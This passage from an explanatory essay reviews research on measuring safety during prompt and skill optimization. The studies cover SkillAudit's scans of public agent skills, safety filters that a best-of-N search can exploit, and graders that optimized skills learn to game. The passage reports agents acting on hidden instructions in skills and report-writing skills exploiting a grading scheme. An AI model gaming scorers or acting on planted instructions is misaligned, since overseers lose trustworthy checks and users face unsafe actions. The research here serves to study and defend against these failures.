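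The last row shows a weakness of limits, which is that they don't penalize increases that stay below them. Unsafe answers rose from 0.8% to 3.1%, apparently from one to four, but the limit was 5%. A developer who takes the most accurate prompt within the limits would ship this one, although the other CAPO prompt gave no unsafe answers and solved only about three fewer problems. Differences of three or four items could be luck, but limits would have the same weakness on a larger test.

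A prompt that meets a safety limit on 128 test items may still have a true rate of unsafe answers above that limit. If four of the 128 answers are unsafe, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) therefore requires the chosen prompt to meet its safety limit with a stated probability, such as 95%. To be 95% confident that one prompt's failure rate is under 5%, a developer needs 59 random test requests without a failure. If the developer picks from 100 candidates after seeing the results, a simple correction for the number of candidates raises this to 149 requests per prompt.

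In *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026), an agent searched for better programs by rewriting the code that builds a model's prompts, controls how often the model is called and reads its answers. The search rewarded accuracy and safety, with a small penalty for token use. In some of the safety tasks, the right response depends on who is asking. For example, a program should refuse to help a user with hepatitis buy tequila. Half of the safety score comes from refusing such requests and half from helping ordinary users with the same thing, so a program can't score well by refusing everyone.

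A search for accuracy alone scored 0.569 on safety and 0.478 on accuracy. A search for both accuracy and safety scored higher on both measures, with 0.781 on safety and 0.539 on accuracy. Five prompt optimizers without a safety objective scored between 0.573 and 0.747 on safety, which suggests that the choice of optimizer affects safety substantially even when none of the optimizers measures it.

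Part of the gain came from written safety guidance given to the rewriting agent. Without that guidance, the safety score fell from 0.781 to 0.716. In terms of the Price equation, this part of the gain is due to transmission rather than selection. The search ran separately for each kind of task, and the safety score comes from the programs for the safety tasks. It therefore doesn't show whether the programs for mathematics or coding would refuse a harmful request.

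Training a model's weights on two aims worked less well in at least one study. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents trained in different ways fell along a single line, with safer agents being less helpful (R² = 0.77). Training on both aims at once only moved the agents to another point on that line. Yet some training examples scored well on both, often through a simple strategy of gathering information and then offering the user clear options without acting. A prompt could ask for that strategy directly, which may be why the prompt with both aims in *FIGS* avoided most of the trade-off.

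### Testing one skill with and without it

Someone who finds a finished skill on a public site can't change how its author selected it, but can still measure its safety. SkillAudit automates this. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) describes its tests of 226 highly ranked public skills. An LLM reads each skill's files and writes three realistic tasks for it. To measure usefulness, which it calls Skill Lift, SkillAudit runs each task once with the skill and once without, and an LLM judge marks both results against the same checklist. With GPT-5.4 in Codex, skills raised the average share of checklist items passed from 76.3% to 94.6%.

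SkillAudit checks safety in two stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first searches a skill's files for 21 kinds of risk, such as hidden instructions or access to passwords. For each risk it finds, SkillAudit then builds a task to test whether the agent takes the dangerous step. A skill starts with 100 points and loses up to 15 for a severe risk, 10 for a medium one and 5 for a minor one, depending on how certain the risk is and whether the agent acted on it. Of the 226 skills, 17 scored below 80, which SkillAudit classifies as risky.

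The correlation between usefulness and safety was 0.11. The most useful of 100 such skills would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average in usefulness but only about 0.28 standard deviations (0.11 × 2.5) above average in safety. Choosing public skills by usefulness therefore seems to have little effect on this kind of safety, so a developer who wants a safe skill also has to check the safety score.

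SkillAudit's safety score can be high even for a skill that makes an agent less safe. If a skill has one severe risk and the agent fully acts on it, the skill still scores 85 points, so SkillAudit would rate it as needing caution, not as risky. A skill with no suspicious text scores 100 without any safety tests. The harmless procedure for publishing a promotional image would probably score 100, although similar procedures made agents more likely to carry out harmful requests.

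The safety tests also run only with the skill present, so they can't show whether the agent would have taken the same dangerous step without it. Adding a matching run without the skill would be easy, because SkillAudit already makes such pairs to measure usefulness. *SelfEvoSkill* (2026) uses pairs of runs to guide how it revises a skill, comparing the agent's actions and files with the task's requirements.

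The result also depends on the model. GPT-5.4 acted on 53% of the risks the scan had found and GPT-5.1 on 37%, both in Codex, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on 23% in Claude Code. GPT-5.4 also gained less from the skills than GPT-5.1 did, because it could already do more of the tasks without them. The same skill can therefore carry more risk and bring less benefit after an upgrade to a stronger model.

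### Added measures have flaws too

A safety measure is another scorer, and a search can exploit its mistakes. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied this problem in selecting answers rather than prompts, in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. A model writes N answers to a request, a safety filter removes those it classifies as unsafe, and a reward model picks the best of the rest. They call it safety hacking when the chosen answer passes the filter but is unsafe.

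If the filter wrongly passes only 1% of the model's answers, but the reward model scores these above every safe answer, then a search over 100 answers has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of selecting an unsafe one. A very accurate filter can therefore fail most of the time if the search is large enough. The risk depends on whether the filter's mistakes tend to be the answers that the reward model scores highest.

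Wachi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write 256 answers to each of 714 harmful requests. As N, the number of answers to choose from, rose from 1 to 256, the share of chosen answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. With a different reward model but the same answers and filter, the share fell to 6.8%. Choosing by score can therefore make the result more or less safe, depending on the scorer.

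This study also has a control that the prompt experiments lack, a random choice among the answers that passed the filter. With the first reward model, choosing by score did increasingly worse than random choice as N grew. This is direct evidence that selection favored unsafe behavior, though among answers rather than saved prompts. The theory assumes that candidates are independent, whereas each round of a prompt optimizer builds on the last. Wachi and colleagues suggest that such searches may amplify a filter's errors more strongly, but they haven't tested this.

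One possible response is to improve the scorer along with the skills, but *DecoEvo* points out that a grading scheme that changes to suit the current system may just become easier to satisfy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, guard against this with a small set of trusted examples. Their program builds a metric from simple detectors, each of which looks for one kind of defect, and adjusts the combination to agree with ten reference items. It then checks the metric against other trusted items that were not used in the adjustment. On code, database queries and reports, skills selected with this metric achieved 88% to 110% of the improvement that the same method achieved with correct answers or the best available grading scheme.

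The trusted examples were essential. When the researchers removed the safeguards based on them, the metric became a detector that no longer measured anything useful. Even with the safeguards, the skills for writing reports came to exploit the grading scheme. An independent judge detected this, and adding one detector fixed it. Afterward, a judge that knew the task preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. These results all concern the quality of the work, and ten examples could represent only a few of the ways an agent might behave unsafely.

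Pulipaka and colleagues raise the same concern about their own benchmark, warning that training a model on their judge's grades would teach it to satisfy that judge's reading of ten rules. They therefore ask people to use the benchmark only for evaluation. The benchmark also doesn't cover agents that use tools, so a prompt that scores well on both sycophancy and support could still make an agent more willing to send out a customer's address.

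Adding measures leaves fewer traits unscored, but some always remain, and the search can exploit any measure that influences the choice. Developers can keep at least one measure out of the search, as Zhang and colleagues did with their independent judge and Wahi did in production with hidden test cases. Like a held-out set, that measure stops being independent if the developer keeps searching until a prompt passes it. The shoe shop could score its candidates on one set of address requests, then test the winner once on another set written by someone else and graded by a person.
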